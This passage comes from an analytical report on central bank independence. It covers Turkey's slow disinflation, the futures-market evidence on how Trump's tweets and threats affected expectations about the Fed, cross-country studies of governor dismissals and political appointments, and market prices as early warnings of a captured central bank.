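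Households overestimate inflation in most countries, so distrust of the CBRT explains at most part of the gap. Some of it may also come from distrust of the official statistics. The independent group ENAG estimated inflation at 44.57% for November 2026, when the official rate was 30.08%, according to Euronews' *Kasımda yıllık enflasyon* (2026). A household that believes ENAG could expect the CBRT to bring inflation down and still give a much higher figure than the forecasters.

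### Why inflation has fallen so slowly

Services explain much of the delay. In November 2026 prices of core goods, such as clothes and appliances, were 16.2% higher than a year earlier, while services prices were 36.2% higher. Iyer and her colleagues at the IMF estimated that when the lira moves, the response of services inflation peaks at only a tenth of the size of the exchange-rate shock, while goods inflation responds more. Keeping the lira fairly stable therefore slowed goods inflation, but did much less to slow the rise in rents, school fees and the price of restaurant meals.

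Rents also follow past inflation, because the law lets landlords who renew a lease raise the rent by as much as average inflation over the previous 12 months. In January 2025 that limit was 58.5%, although inflation had already fallen to 44.4% and the CBRT was aiming for 21%. An earlier government cap of 25% on increases for existing tenants made the problem worse. Landlords raised rents sharply after it ended in July 2024, and Iyer and colleagues suggest that such caps also lead people to set very high prices in new contracts. Annual rent inflation reached 120% in the summer of 2024. It has fallen every month since and was 38.6% in November 2026.

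Wages also depend partly on past inflation. The minimum wage, which covers over 40% of workers outside farming, rose by 30% in January 2025 and 27% in January 2026. Inflation in the previous year had been 44% and 31% respectively, and the CBRT's targets for the coming year were 21% and 16%. The increase was therefore about 40% of the way from the target to past inflation in 2025, and about 70% in 2026. The government has a large say in the minimum wage, so even the state was relying less on the central bank's target. Protecting low-paid workers from inflation was a reasonable motive, but the increases made the target harder to reach.

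Government spending explains the missed inflation target well in 2024 but poorly in later years. The IMF had asked for budget measures worth about 2.5% of GDP over 2024 and 2025 to help reduce inflation. In 2024 the budget instead added demand worth 1.7% of GDP, partly because of rebuilding after the February 2023 earthquakes. The government tightened the budget strongly in 2025, but the CBRT missed its target again.

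Energy matters mainly in 2026. Bianet's *Turkey's inflation stands at 30% in November as essential expenses rise faster* gives an annual rise in energy prices of 48.26%. But before the war began, investors already expected inflation of about 23% at the end of the year. Inflation in November was 14 points above the 16% target, and investors had forecast about seven of those points before the energy shock. The war accounts for at most the other seven, which also include the effects of food prices and any other surprise after January. Similarly, Karahan himself put the underlying trend of inflation in November at about 24% a year, eight points above the target.

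Karahan also argues that inflation would have been much higher without tight money, because similar shocks in the past did far more damage. He is probably right, but the 2022 energy shock was much larger, so the comparison overstates how much the CBRT's policy helped.

*Decomposing supply- and demand-driven inflation in Turkey* tries to separate the causes statistically. When the price and quantity of a category of spending both rise unexpectedly, the method treats demand as the likely cause, and when the price rises but the quantity falls, supply. Supply accounted for more of Turkey's inflation than demand throughout the period after the pandemic, and tighter monetary policy reduced the demand part. The CBRT was still responsible for some of the supply part, because the method counts a fall in the lira as a supply shock, since it raises the cost of imports, and the rate cuts of 2021 caused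 much of that fall.

Neither study separates the effect of lost credibility from that of backward-looking contracts. Iyer and colleagues measure how closely each month's inflation follows the previous month's, and find that this persistence jumped in 2018 and again at the end of 2021. Either cause would produce that pattern. Each also reinforces the other, because people who distrust a target have more reason to tie their contracts to past inflation.

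A simpler explanation is that Turkey has not yet had the slump that usually brings inflation down. The economy grew by 3.3% in 2024 and about 4.1% in 2025, and unemployment fell. The IMF estimates that output in 2025 was only 0.2% below the level the economy could sustain. Cutting inflation from 75% to 30% has caused surprisingly little loss of output, and cutting the remaining 25 points may cause more.

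### Independence or permission

Since 2023 the CBRT has raised rates before an election and again after a political crisis. A bank following Erdoğan's wishes as they stood in 2021 would have done neither. However, Erdoğan had approved the policy, so these decisions do not show what would happen if he and Karahan disagreed. Burns's independence is hard to judge for the same reason, since his beliefs matched Nixon's demands in the months that mattered most.

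The central bank's freedom to run conventional policy is better described as permission Erdoğan can revoke than as restored independence, because the law still gives the bank little protection. He kept all the powers he had used against earlier governors, and his government maintains that the 2024 court ruling on dismissals left his authority intact. In February 2026 the IMF was still calling for more central bank independence.

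Turkey's need for foreign money probably protects Karahan more than any law does. In Hungary, the IMF and the EU lost their influence once the government could borrow elsewhere. Turkey's total reserves reached $218 billion in January 2026, helped by the high price of gold. Erdoğan still kept Karahan, which suggests that his permission for conventional policy can outlast an emergency. But the comfortable period was short. By late November reserves had fallen to $136.7 billion, and net reserves excluding swaps (borrowed currency that the bank must return) were slightly below zero, according to Daily Sabah's *CBRT reserves at 2.5-year low as physical gold holdings drop sharply*.

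On 26 November the CBRT suspended the weekly auctions in which it lends to commercial banks at 36%. Banks may now have to borrow overnight at 39%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Central Bank suspends one-week repo auctions*. The CBRT may have wanted a temporary measure that it could reverse quickly. But earlier governors also tightened this way to avoid visibly raising the policy rate, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

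## Trump's attacks on Powell and what market prices showed

Donald Trump attacked the Fed in public, where traders could react within seconds, so researchers have the exact time of each attack and market prices from before and after it. Nobody has such data for Nixon's conversations with Burns. The prices are good evidence of the effect traders expected the pressure to have, but much weaker evidence of its actual effect.

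### The attacks of 2018 and 2019

Trump nominated Jerome Powell as Fed chairman in November 2017. The Fed had been raising interest rates slowly since December 2015, and it raised them four more times in 2018, to between 2.25% and 2.5%. On 16 April 2018 Trump complained on Twitter that Russia and China were devaluing their currencies while "the U.S. keeps raising interest rates. Not acceptable!"

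Camous and Matveev (2019), in *Furor over the Fed*, found 88 tweets by Trump about the Fed between Powell's nomination and 18 September 2019. They studied the 39 trading days on which Trump tweeted about the Fed and the Fed announced no decision, 28 of which came after 1 May 2019. His tone became harsher. On 19 August he called for an interest rate cut of at least 100 basis points, and four days later he asked whether Powell or China's leader, Xi Jinping, was the "bigger enemy". In September he wanted rates at "ZERO, or less".

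On 18 June 2019 Bloomberg reported that Trump had asked White House lawyers about removing Powell. Its sources thought Trump could not fire Powell without cause but might be able to demote him from chairman to ordinary governor.

The Fed cut its policy rate by 25 basis points on 31 July, its first cut in 11 years, and made cuts of the same size in September and October. The three cuts reversed most of the previous year's rises.

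### Measuring a tweet in the futures market

A federal funds future is a contract that settles at 100 minus the average federal funds rate in a given month. If traders expect the rate to average 2.20% next March, the March contract trades at about 97.80. If their forecast falls to 2.19%, the price rises to 97.81. The price also includes a small risk premium, but this is unlikely to change much in a few minutes.

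A high-frequency study compares the price just before an event with the price just after it. Hundreds of things move expected interest rates over a month, but in any five minutes there is usually little other news, so if the price jumps, the event probably caused it.

Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019), in *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, applied this method to Trump's tweets, and Roberto Gómez-Cram later joined them as a co-author. In the 2022 revision, they proceeded as follows:

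1. They searched Trump's account for words such as "fed", "rate" and "Powell", from the start of his first campaign in June 2015 until he left office in January 2021.
2. They kept tweets that clearly pressed the Fed for lower rates. They dropped any that discussed trade or tariffs, or that coincided with other important news.
3. For each futures contract, they compared the last trade at least six seconds before the tweet with the first trade at least five minutes after it.
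4. They grouped the contracts by how many Fed meetings would take place before the contract settled.

The Fed normally changes rates only at its eight meetings a year, so a contract that settles before the next meeting should not react to a tweet about interest rates. That makes it a check on the method. The table gives the average change in the expected rate, in basis points.

| Fed meetings before settlement | Within five minutes | Within a day |
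|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.16 | −1.88 |
| 5 to 8 | −0.27 | −2.12 |
| 9 to 10 | −0.31 | −2.65 |
| 11 to 12 | −0.64 | −2.86 |
| All with at least one | −0.26 | −2.15 |

A fall of 0.26 basis points is very small. If traders thought the Fed would either leave rates alone or cut them by 25 basis points, a tweet raised the probability of a cut by about one percentage point (0.26 ÷ 25). The Fed's own announcements moved futures by about 2.2 basis points on average, according to the researchers' summary on the economics site VoxEU. Still, of 50 regular economic releases, such as retail sales, only five had a larger effect than the tweets for a surprise of typical size. These contracts mostly trade in steps of half a basis point, so many tweets must have moved the price very little or not at all, while a few moved it a lot.

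The five-minute changes add up to −10 basis points for contracts covering the next one to four meetings and −27 basis points for those covering nine or more.

The evidence that the tweets moved expectations is strong. Contracts that settled before the next meeting did not react, and later contracts did not react when Bianchi and colleagues tested randomly chosen tweets. The average is based on 647 observations, but each is one contract's reaction to one tweet, so there were far fewer separate events.

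The distant contracts moved most. If the tweets had only made traders expect an already likely cut sooner, only the near contracts would have moved. Eurodollar futures, which depend on a three-month interest rate and trade years ahead, show the same pattern. Their largest fall, 0.89 basis points, was in contracts 21 to 24 meetings away, which is almost three years. For a tweet sent in August 2019, that reaches the middle of 2022, a few months after Powell's term as chairman was due to end. Traders may therefore have expected a more obliging successor, not only a change of mind by Powell.

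The Bloomberg report about removing Powell fits this explanation. It lowered expected rates at long horizons by as much as 4 basis points, about 15 times the effect of an average tweet. Replacing the chairman would take time, so the effect should be largest at long horizons.

### Pressure or bad news

Traders would also expect lower rates if they read a tweet as a sign that the economy was weakening, for example because Trump was about to raise tariffs. Many of his attacks came during his trade war with China, so this is a serious alternative explanation.

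The one-day estimates are about eight times as large as the five-minute ones. This may be because traders needed time to absorb what they had read, as Bianchi and colleagues suggest, but one-day estimates are also particularly vulnerable to the effects of other news.

Camous and Matveev's results show how much this can matter, because they used daily prices throughout. On days with tweets, the rate that traders expected after the next Fed meeting fell by an average of 0.88 basis points, compared with a rise of 0.06 on other days. They present this as support for the high-frequency findings. But their list of tweets gives the price change for each day, and two of the 39 days account for more than two-thirds of the total fall:

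- On 1 August 2019 the expected rate fell by 10 basis points. Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods that day.
- On 5 August it fell by 13.75 basis points. China had let its currency drop to its lowest level in over a decade, and Trump's tweet was about that.

Without these two days, the average fall is about 0.3 basis points. Camous and Matveev also found that the expected rate fell by 1.78 basis points on the 17 days with trade news and by 0.18 on the 22 days without. The standard error of the second figure is about 0.6, so the true change could easily be zero. They report a significant effect from a regression that controls for several other influences, but the daily data add little to the five-minute evidence.

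The same caution applies to a 2020 study by the economist Peter Tillmann, which Camous and Matveev describe. He used daily Treasury bond yields and found that long-term interest rates fell after Trump commented on monetary policy.

Bianchi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using a short window and dropping tweets about trade. This helps a great deal, though a tweet can carry news about tariffs without mentioning them. They single out the tweet "Now the Fed can show their stuff!" for its large effect. Trump posted it on 23 August 2019, the day China announced tariffs on American goods. In another tweet that morning, he said the Fed had spoken without knowing "what I am doing, which will be announced shortly". He raised tariffs on Chinese goods that afternoon. A trader who guessed that he would do so had good reason to expect lower rates even from a completely independent Fed.

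Other prices can help to separate the two explanations.

| What traders conclude from a tweet | Expected policy rate | Share prices | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed will give in | Falls | Rise | Rises |
| The economy is weakening | Falls | Fall | Falls |

Share prices rose after the tweets, which favours the first explanation. But the average rise was only 0.0028% within five minutes and 0.0171% within a day, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Baretti and colleagues found that calls for lower rates left inflation expectations unchanged, which supports neither explanation.

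Long-term bond yields also fell after the tweets, whereas in Turkey they rose during the rate cuts of late 2021. American investors may have thought the Fed would give in slightly to Trump without losing control of inflation.

The report about removing Powell is a better test than most of the tweets because it had nothing to do with tariffs or growth. Expected rates still fell, which suggests that traders associated presidential control with lower rates, though this is only one event. A fuller test would measure breakeven inflation minute by minute and compare how it moved after threats to Powell's job and after ordinary complaints about the economy, because traders learn more from threats about control of the Fed and less about growth.

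### Whether the Fed gave in

Even if traders expected the Fed to yield to Trump, they could have been wrong. The Fed had ordinary economic reasons to cut rates in 2019. Inflation was below its 2% target, the trade war was discouraging business investment, and central banks in several other countries were cutting. Trump's tariffs contributed to these reasons, so he may have obtained lower rates partly by creating a problem for the Fed to offset.

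Bianchi and colleagues think the tweets did affect policy. One of their two pieces of evidence is that futures prices predicted interest rates better after a tweet than before it. The average error shrank by 1.75% within five minutes and by 18% within a day, so expectations had moved in the direction the Fed later took.

The pandemic probably accounts for much of this. The Fed cut rates almost to zero in March 2020 for reasons unrelated to Trump's tweets, so anything that had lowered expected rates for 2020, even by accident, brought forecasts closer to the outcome. The error measure magnifies this effect because it divides each error by the actual rate in the contract's month. An improvement of 2 basis points counts as 1% when the rate is 2%, but as 20% when the rate is 0.1%.

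They also used a vector autoregression, the kind of model that Drechsel used. They added up the futures market's reactions to tweets in each month and estimated what usually followed. They estimated that by early 2020 the tweets had lowered the policy rate by about 0.7 percentage points, raised real GDP by 1.5% and at one point raised share prices by almost 18%.

These effects are too large to believe. The Fed's three cuts in 2019 totalled 0.75 percentage points, and the estimate attributes almost none of that to the trade war or low inflation. The estimate is probably too high because the monthly totals partly measure how often Trump tweeted. He tweeted most in the summer of 2019, when trade tensions were also pushing the Fed towards cutting, so the model can't easily separate the effect of the tweets from that of the trade tensions. The five-minute reactions imply a much smaller effect.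 If the Fed had cut rates over the next few meetings by as much as traders inferred from the tweets, the cuts would have totalled 0.1 percentage points.

Other evidence suggests that the Fed resisted. Between November 2017 and September 2019, its decisions were on average 0.6 basis points tighter than traders had expected the day before. Camous and Matveev rightly treat this as inconclusive, because such surprises have many causes. Çakmaklı and colleagues found no significant effect of Trump's comments, which also suggests that the Fed resisted.

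The tweets could also have worked indirectly. The Fed dislikes disappointing markets, because a rate that stays higher than traders expected tightens credit. Bianchi and colleagues note that people gave this as one reason for the July cut. If the tweets helped create the expectation of a cut, they could have lowered the policy rate without any official giving in to Trump.

This would be hard to detect. The Fed publishes transcripts of its meetings after about five years, but a member influenced in this way would talk about market expectations, not the president. Comparing the Fed's decisions with its own forecasts might be more useful. Easing in 2019 that the forecasts don't explain, like the easing the Romers found for late 1971, would point to political pressure, though an honest misjudgment could produce it too.

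### Trump's second term

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and soon called Powell a "stubborn mule" and a "major loser" (Fortune, 2025). He demanded interest rates as low as 1%. After backing away from firing Powell, he turned his attention to other members of the rate-setting committee.

In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom President Joe Biden had appointed, alleging that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed, which she denies. No president had tried to fire a sitting Fed governor before, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. The Justice Department also investigated Powell and dropped the investigation in April 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Trump establishes committee to investigate Fed governor Lisa Cook*, an unsigned article on an Argentine site.

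In June 2026 the Supreme Court blocked Trump from removing Cook while her lawsuit continues, but left him free to try again if he gave her proper notice and a chance to respond (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

Kevin Warsh succeeded Powell as chairman in May 2026, although Powell kept his seat on the Board. Trump said he would not have chosen Warsh unless he was confident that Warsh would lower rates, according to Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026). In July, Trump said he would defer to Warsh.

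In September, with inflation high and less than two months before congressional elections, Warsh's Fed raised its policy rate by 25 basis points, to between 3.75% and 4%. The increase is good evidence that appointing the chairman does not guarantee a president control of the Fed. Reuters attributes Warsh's hard line to persistent inflation and to market doubts about his independence. If that is right, Trump's demands made it harder for his own appointee to cut rates, because investors would have seen a cut as obedience to Trump.

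The next decision is more ambiguous. On 28 October, six days before the elections, the committee voted ten to two to leave rates unchanged. Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Reserve Bank, wanted another rise. Inflation had been higher than forecasters expected, which supported their view, but senior officials had already indicated that they were in no hurry to raise rates, according to Geo News' *Fed keeps rates unchanged as strong growth and stubborn inflation complicate outlook* (2026). Warsh said politics had played no part. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), he noted that inflation had exceeded the target for nearly six years and said, "It's our responsibility to get inflation down."

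Trump has blamed the September rise on Warsh's "hostile" and "partisan" colleagues rather than on Warsh himself. On 9 October the White House announced an inquiry into whether there was cause to fire Cook. Its three members all owe their posts to Trump, and one, Kevin Hassett, is his chief economic adviser. Cook's lawyers called the panel a "façade" for a decision already made. The White House moved the hearing from 5 November to 14 December, and in mid-November the lawyers said Cook would not attend, according to EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026), which cites CNBC.

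Cook's absence would not have changed October's decision. But removing her would let Trump nominate her replacement on the Board, which holds a majority of the votes on interest rates.

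## Governor dismissals and political pressure compared across countries

Argentina, Hungary and Turkey are well known because their governments went unusually far, so they are a poor guide to how often governments bend central banks or what usually follows. To find out, researchers have listed changes of governor and episodes of pressure in dozens of countries.

### How common pressure and political departures are

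*Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder 2021) covers 118 central banks in every quarter from 2010 to 2018. Binder searched the regular country reports of two business-information firms, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Business Monitor International. For each bank, she recorded whether the reports described political pressure, whether the government wanted looser or tighter monetary policy, and whether the bank was resisting or giving in. About 10% of the banks faced reported pressure in an average year, nearly always for looser policy.

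The same central banks tended to face political pressure repeatedly. If each bank had a 10% chance of pressure every year, regardless of past pressure, about 61% would experience it at least once in nine years (1 − 0.9⁹). The actual share was 39%, according to Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*. Turkey's central bank was under pressure in 60% of quarters. The share of banks under pressure in a single quarter peaked at 14%, in early 2019.

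Governments weaken the laws that protect central bank independence much less often. About 1.5% of central banks lost some legal independence each year from 2010 to 2012. After 2016, 35 reforms increased legal independence and seven reduced it, according to the Frankfurt monetary research institute IMFS (2026).

The most recent count of politically motivated changes of governor is in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, by Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), three economists, two of them at the IMF. They examined 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They classed a change as routine if it followed the rules and the press mentioned neither friction with the government nor political favour for the successor. All three then read the news about the remaining cases and excluded those explained by a personal scandal, which left 50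 politically motivated changes.

| | Central banks | Changes of governor | Politically motivated | Years per political change at one bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging markets | 17 | 93 | 45 (48%) | 9 |
| Advanced economies | 11 | 39 | 5 (13%) | 55 |

The last column shows the total years of data divided by the number of political changes. Individual banks differed widely from the averages. Eleven of the 28 had no political changes, while in four emerging markets at least three-quarters of changes were political. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others.

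Governments sometimes make politically motivated changes of governor for reasons other than punishing a refusal to cut rates. Bolhuis and colleagues give Argentina in 2015 as a clear example of such a change, and there Macri replaced the governor with Sturzenegger, who wanted lower inflation. Their category also includes governors who served a full term but whose successor was a political choice, so their figures overstate the number of sackings.

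### Governor turnover and inflation

Counting how often governors change is the oldest way to measure independence in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, who also built the legal index described earlier, did this in 1992 for 72 countries over the four decades to 1989. Industrial countries with greater legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence explained little of the difference in inflation, but countries that frequently changed governors tended to have higher inflation.

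This correlation could arise even if governors had no influence on inflation. Suppose researchers have 100 observations, each covering one country in one year. In 20 of them, an oil shock or a budget crisis has pushed inflation to 20%. In the other 80, inflation is 4%. Governments often blame the governor for high inflation, so they dismiss 30% of governors in the first group and 5% in the second. Inflation then stays the same for another year, whether or not the government dismissed the governor.

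| Inflation this year | Observations | Governors dismissed | Inflation next year, governor dismissed | Inflation next year, governor kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 6 | 20% | 20% |
| 4% | 80 | 4 | 4% | 4% |
| All | 100 | 10 | 13.6% | 6.5% |

Inflation averages 13.6% after a dismissal and 6.5% otherwise, although no dismissal had any effect. The gap disappears when researchers compare countries that started with the same inflation rate.

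Comparing inflation before and after each dismissal can mislead in the opposite direction. If inflation in the first group fell back to 12% as the shock faded, dismissing the governor would appear to have lowered it. Something like this happened in Turkey in 2019, when inflation fell after Erdoğan removed Çetinkaya.

In *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?*, Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) used data on 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that governors were more likely to lose their posts when inflation was high, when the political system was unstable, around elections and late in their terms. Once they allowed for the effect of inflation on turnover, turnover no longer explained differences in inflation between countries to a statistically significant degree. They concluded that turnover is a poor indicator of central bank independence.

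The evidence on instability and elections is firmer than the evidence on inflation. A 2006 draft of a companion study, *When is a central bank governor fired?*, lists high inflation among the causes of turnover. The published version, *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (2010), focuses on governors who left before their legal term ended. Its main conclusions mention instability, elections and a high ratio of private credit to GDP, but not inflation.

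The measure can also be improved by recording why each governor left. Bolhuis and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Vuletin and Zhu that separated early removals and replacements with government allies from routine changes at the end of a term, and found that only the first two raised inflation. Separating them is more informative than a raw count, but a government can still remove a governor early because inflation is already rising.

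### Appointments of political allies

Turnover also misses governors who keep their jobs by obeying, so several recent studies look at appointments instead. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, collected 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They scored each appointment on three questions:

- Did the new governor lack ties to the government through a previous job, ideology or family? About 44% did.
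- Did the English-language press treat the appointment as free of political motives? It did in 62.5% of cases.
- Did academic economists from the country consider the governor independent when appointed? They did in about 61% of cases.

The score is the average of the three answers and runs from 0 (fully political) to 1 (fully independent). A score one standard deviation (0.37) higher was associated with 0.46 percentage points less inflation during the governor's tenure and a 4.1-point lower probability of a sovereign debt crisis. If the relationship is linear, inflation would be about 1.2 points higher under a fully political appointee than under a fully independent one (0.46 ÷ 0.37).

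Ioannidou and colleagues warn that the governor may not be the cause of this, because governments might appoint allies more often when inflation is high and budgets are tight. The survey answers could also be biased, because the economists gave them in 2020 and their memory of an appointment in 1990 could reflect the inflation that followed it. Biographical records are less vulnerable to hindsight, but a governor who was once a minister is not necessarily compliant.

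Bolhuis and colleagues try harder to isolate cause and effect. They followed each economy for 24 months after a political change was announced and compared it with countries where no change occurred. They also adjusted for recent movements in inflation, growth, the exchange rate and short-term interest rates, which resembles comparing countries within the same row of the table above. They found no significant sign that the countries had already been drifting apart before the announcement, which would have made the comparison suspect.

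After a political change of governor, short-term interest rates fell, both before and after adjusting for inflation, while inflation and economic growth rose. Routine changes of governor had no notable effect on interest rates. Forecasts of the government's budget balance barely moved, which makes it less likely that higher public spending caused the growth. The estimates for inflation are very uncertain, though the average increase over the first year is statistically significant. A government may also know about coming price rises or spending plans that don't appear in past data or forecasts, and adjusting for past data cannot correct for this.

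The extra growth matches what happens in the first year under the pliant banker in the inflation-bias example. Drechsel found no clear gain in output from presidential pressure on the Fed, but his estimates are uncertain enough that the two results are compatible. Replacing a governor is also different from calling one repeatedly.

The effects were larger when the new governor was "unorthodox", meaning willing to depart from conventional tools and rules or to help finance the government. However, Bolhuis and colleagues classified governors using press coverage of each governor's whole term. Governors who let inflation rise would be more likely to be labeled unorthodox, so the classification may explain some of the difference.

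Binder also found that political pressure was associated with higher inflation that took longer to fade. Inflation tended to rise even when the bank reportedly resisted. Binder suggests that pressure damages the bank's credibility because people fear it might give in later. But a government that demands low rates may also be spending heavily, which could raise inflation without any change in the bank's credibility. Her result is weaker evidence that pressure causes inflation than the comparison by Bolhuis and colleagues.

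### Which central banks resist

Legal independence does little to deter pressure. Binder found almost no relationship between a central bank's score for legal independence and how often it faced pressure. Turkey's central bank scored about 0.9 out of 1, higher than roughly 90% of the others.

Rules against dismissal seem to work better, but governments find ways around them. In an earlier version of their study, Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues (2023) found that at central banks free to set monetary policy, stronger legal protection for governors was associated with fewer irregular successions but more appointments of people tied to the government. They call this a seesaw effect, in which politicians who lose one means of control turn to another. Politicians have more reason to choose a governor carefully if that person will control interest rates and be hard to remove.

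Populist governments also seem to prefer quieter methods than dismissal. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, in *Populism and central bank independence*, studied about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 and found that when populism grew within a country, legal independence fell by 4.6 or 11.7 percentage points, depending on the index. But populist governments were no more likely than others to remove a governor early. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that dismissals alarm investors and that pressure may be enough. Gavin and Manger (2023), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, also predict that populists will often subdue a bank without changing its legal status.

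Political competition offers some protection. Binder found more pressure from governments that faced few checks and balances or weak electoral competition. Ioannidou and colleagues found more independent appointments in countries with greater democratic accountability. But Dreher and colleagues found that elections and instability raise turnover, because a new government often wants its own governor. Competition may therefore discourage a government from pressuring the central bank while making it more likely that the governor changes when the government does.

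Foreign lenders and the EU appear to help protect central bank independence while a country needs them. In the 2023 version of the appointments study, legal reforms led to more independent appointments only around EU accession or during an IMF programme. This fits Turkey in 2023, when a shortage of dollars pushed Erdoğan towards a conventional governor. It fits Hungary only in part, since EU rules protected Simor's term but left Orbán free to choose his successor.

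Whether a currency peg protects governors is much less clear. A central bank with a peg must set interest rates to hold the exchange rate, so a government gains less by replacing the governor unless it is willing to abandon the peg. But Bolhuis and colleagues left political changes under pegs out of their estimates. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reports an ECB study in which reforms lowered inflation most in democracies and in countries with flexible exchange rates. That result is about inflation rather than dismissals, but it fits the idea that independence matters less under a peg.

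### Hungary and Turkey beside the averages

In the 57-country study, a fully political appointment is associated with about 1.2 percentage points of extra inflation, but Hungary and Turkey were both far from that average. After Matolcsy moved from the economy ministry to Hungary's central bank, inflation fell almost to zero for several years. In Turkey under Kavcıoğlu, inflation had risen by about 70 points at its peak. The average combines many appointments that made little difference with a few that were followed by severe inflation, so it is a poor forecast for any one country.

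Governor turnover gives an even more misleading picture of the two. Hungary changed governors twice between 2010 and 2025, or once every eight years, which would make its central bank look very secure. Turkey changed governors four times between 2019 and 2023, but kept the same one throughout 2022, when inflation passed 85%. Erdoğan had dismissed three members of the rate-setting committee the previous autumn, but governor turnover doesn't include those dismissals.

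News reports can reveal some of the political pressure that governor turnover misses, but they work best when the bank and the government are in open conflict. Nixon's telephone calls to Burns would not have appeared in a country report. A database of reported pressure could show pressure falling when a government no longer needs to criticise its central bank, as in Turkey after 2019. Reports may also exaggerate the link between pressure and inflation, because analysts have more reason to investigate a central bank when prices are rising quickly.

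The motive behind a demand or a departure can be equally hard to code. Japan is among the seven countries with the most frequent pressure in Binder's data, but its government was pressing the central bank to end years of falling prices, which was also part of the bank's job. Bolhuis and colleagues classed Erkan's 2024 resignation in Turkey as non-political because it followed a scandal about her family and her deputy succeeded her. That seems reasonable, but a government can use a scandal as a pretext. Trump cited alleged mortgage fraud when he tried to fire Lisa Cook, and a researcher coding that case would have to judge whether that was his real reason.

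## Market prices and inflation expectations as early warning of capture

Investors lose money when they misjudge a central bank, so they have good reason to notice capture that doesn't show up in governor turnover or press reports. The prices at which they trade are public, and those prices and surveys of expected inflation can give early warning if they move before a captured bank does damage.

### What each signal measures

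The exchange rate depends on expected interest rates and expected prices. Kuttner and Posen (2007), in *Do Markets Care Who Chairs the Central Bank?*, use a standard equation, which in simplified notation is

e = (sum of expected foreign interest rates minus expected domestic ones) + E

Suppose investors decide that a captured central bank will keep its interest rate 2 percentage points lower for three years than they had thought, and that domestic prices will end up 5% higher. The expected lower rate makes foreign currency 6% more expensive today. The expected rise in domestic prices adds another 5%, because it raises the expected long-run price of foreign currency. The domestic currency should therefore lose about a tenth of its value at once. The fall will be smaller if investors expect high inflation to force interest rates up later.

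A long-term bond yield is roughly the average short-term rate investors expect over the bond's life, plus a term premium for tying up their money. If they come to expect rates 2 points lower for two years and then 2 points higher for eight, the two-year yield falls by 2 points and the ten-year yield rises by 1.2 ((−2 × 2 + 2 × 8) ÷ 10). The widening gap between the two yields is a better sign of capture than either yield alone, because bad economic news usually lowers both.

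Breakeven inflation is the yield on ordinary government bonds minus the yield on government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. Capture should raise it, but frightened investors often buy ordinary government bonds because they are easy to sell, which can lower breakeven inflation even as fear of capture rises.

The price of insurance against a government default is a less direct measure. If investors expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, insurance that costs 3% a year implies a yearly default risk of about 5% (3 ÷ 60). The insurance usually covers dollar debt, and a captured central bank cannot print dollars. Capture can even reduce the risk of default for a while. Argentine bonds rallied after Fernández announced that she would pay creditors from the central bank's reserves.

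Surveys measure both the average and the spread of expected inflation. The spread can widen before the average moves much, because some households change their minds before others. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), the economist Ricardo Reis combined the spread of American households' answers with professional and market forecasts, and found that expectations drifted by 2.3 percentage points between 1967 and 1971. Burns took over the Fed only in 1970, so the drift was a warning about inflation more than about Nixon's pressure. Reis published his estimate in 2021, about 50 years after policymakers could have acted on it.

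### Price reactions to a change of governor

Kuttner and Posen studied 50 appointments and 12 unscheduled departures of central bank governors in 15 industrial countries between 1974 and 2006. A tougher governor should strengthen the currency and a more lenient one should weaken it, so they tested whether prices moved more than usual in either direction. They compared each day's change with the typical daily change over the previous 90 days. After they dropped one extreme case from Finland, 11 of the 61 remaining announcements (18%) moved the exchange rate by more than 1.96 standard deviations, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A move of two standard deviations was typically about 1.1% for a currency and 9 basis points for a bond yield.

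The moves had no common direction, so investors did not generally assume that a new governor would be weak. Kuttner and Posen found no significant reaction to new governors at banks that had some independence and an explicit target for inflation or the money supply. Unscheduled departures also had no significant effect, but there were only 12, and Kuttner and Posen calculated that the better of their tests would usually miss a moderate effect in a sample that small.

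Investors can also misjudge a new governor. In 1989 Australian bond yields rose by 15 basis points when the government chose Bernie Fraser, the head of its Treasury department, to run the central bank. Critics had predicted that he would give in to political pressure for lower rates, but he later introduced inflation targeting.

The evidence from poorer countries is less mixed. *Do Markets Care About Central Bank Governor Changes?* (Moser and Dreher, 2007) examined 44 departures and 21 appointments in 20 emerging markets, including Argentina, Hungary and Turkey, from 1992 to 2006. The currency fell by about 1.4% on average on the day a governor left before the end of their term, and rose by about 0.2% when the departure was on schedule. The 1.4% average comes from only 32 departures and falls just short of significance at the usual 95% level, though the paper's regressions give stronger results.

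Only 14 of the 41 departures with exchange-rate data moved the currency significantly, even at the lenient 90% level, where chance alone would produce about four. After an irregular departure, the currency fell on average by more than 2% in countries whose central banks had stronger legal independence, nearly twice as much as elsewhere. Moser and Dreher attribute the difference to investors learning less from a dismissal when they already think politicians control the bank. If so, the exchange rate is least informative about interference where there has already been a lot of it.

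Both studies measure reactions to public news, and a newspaper reader would have learned of the dismissal just as quickly. The price adds an estimate of how much investors think the news matters. Moser and Dreher look only at the day of the announcement, so their results do not show whether the losses lasted.

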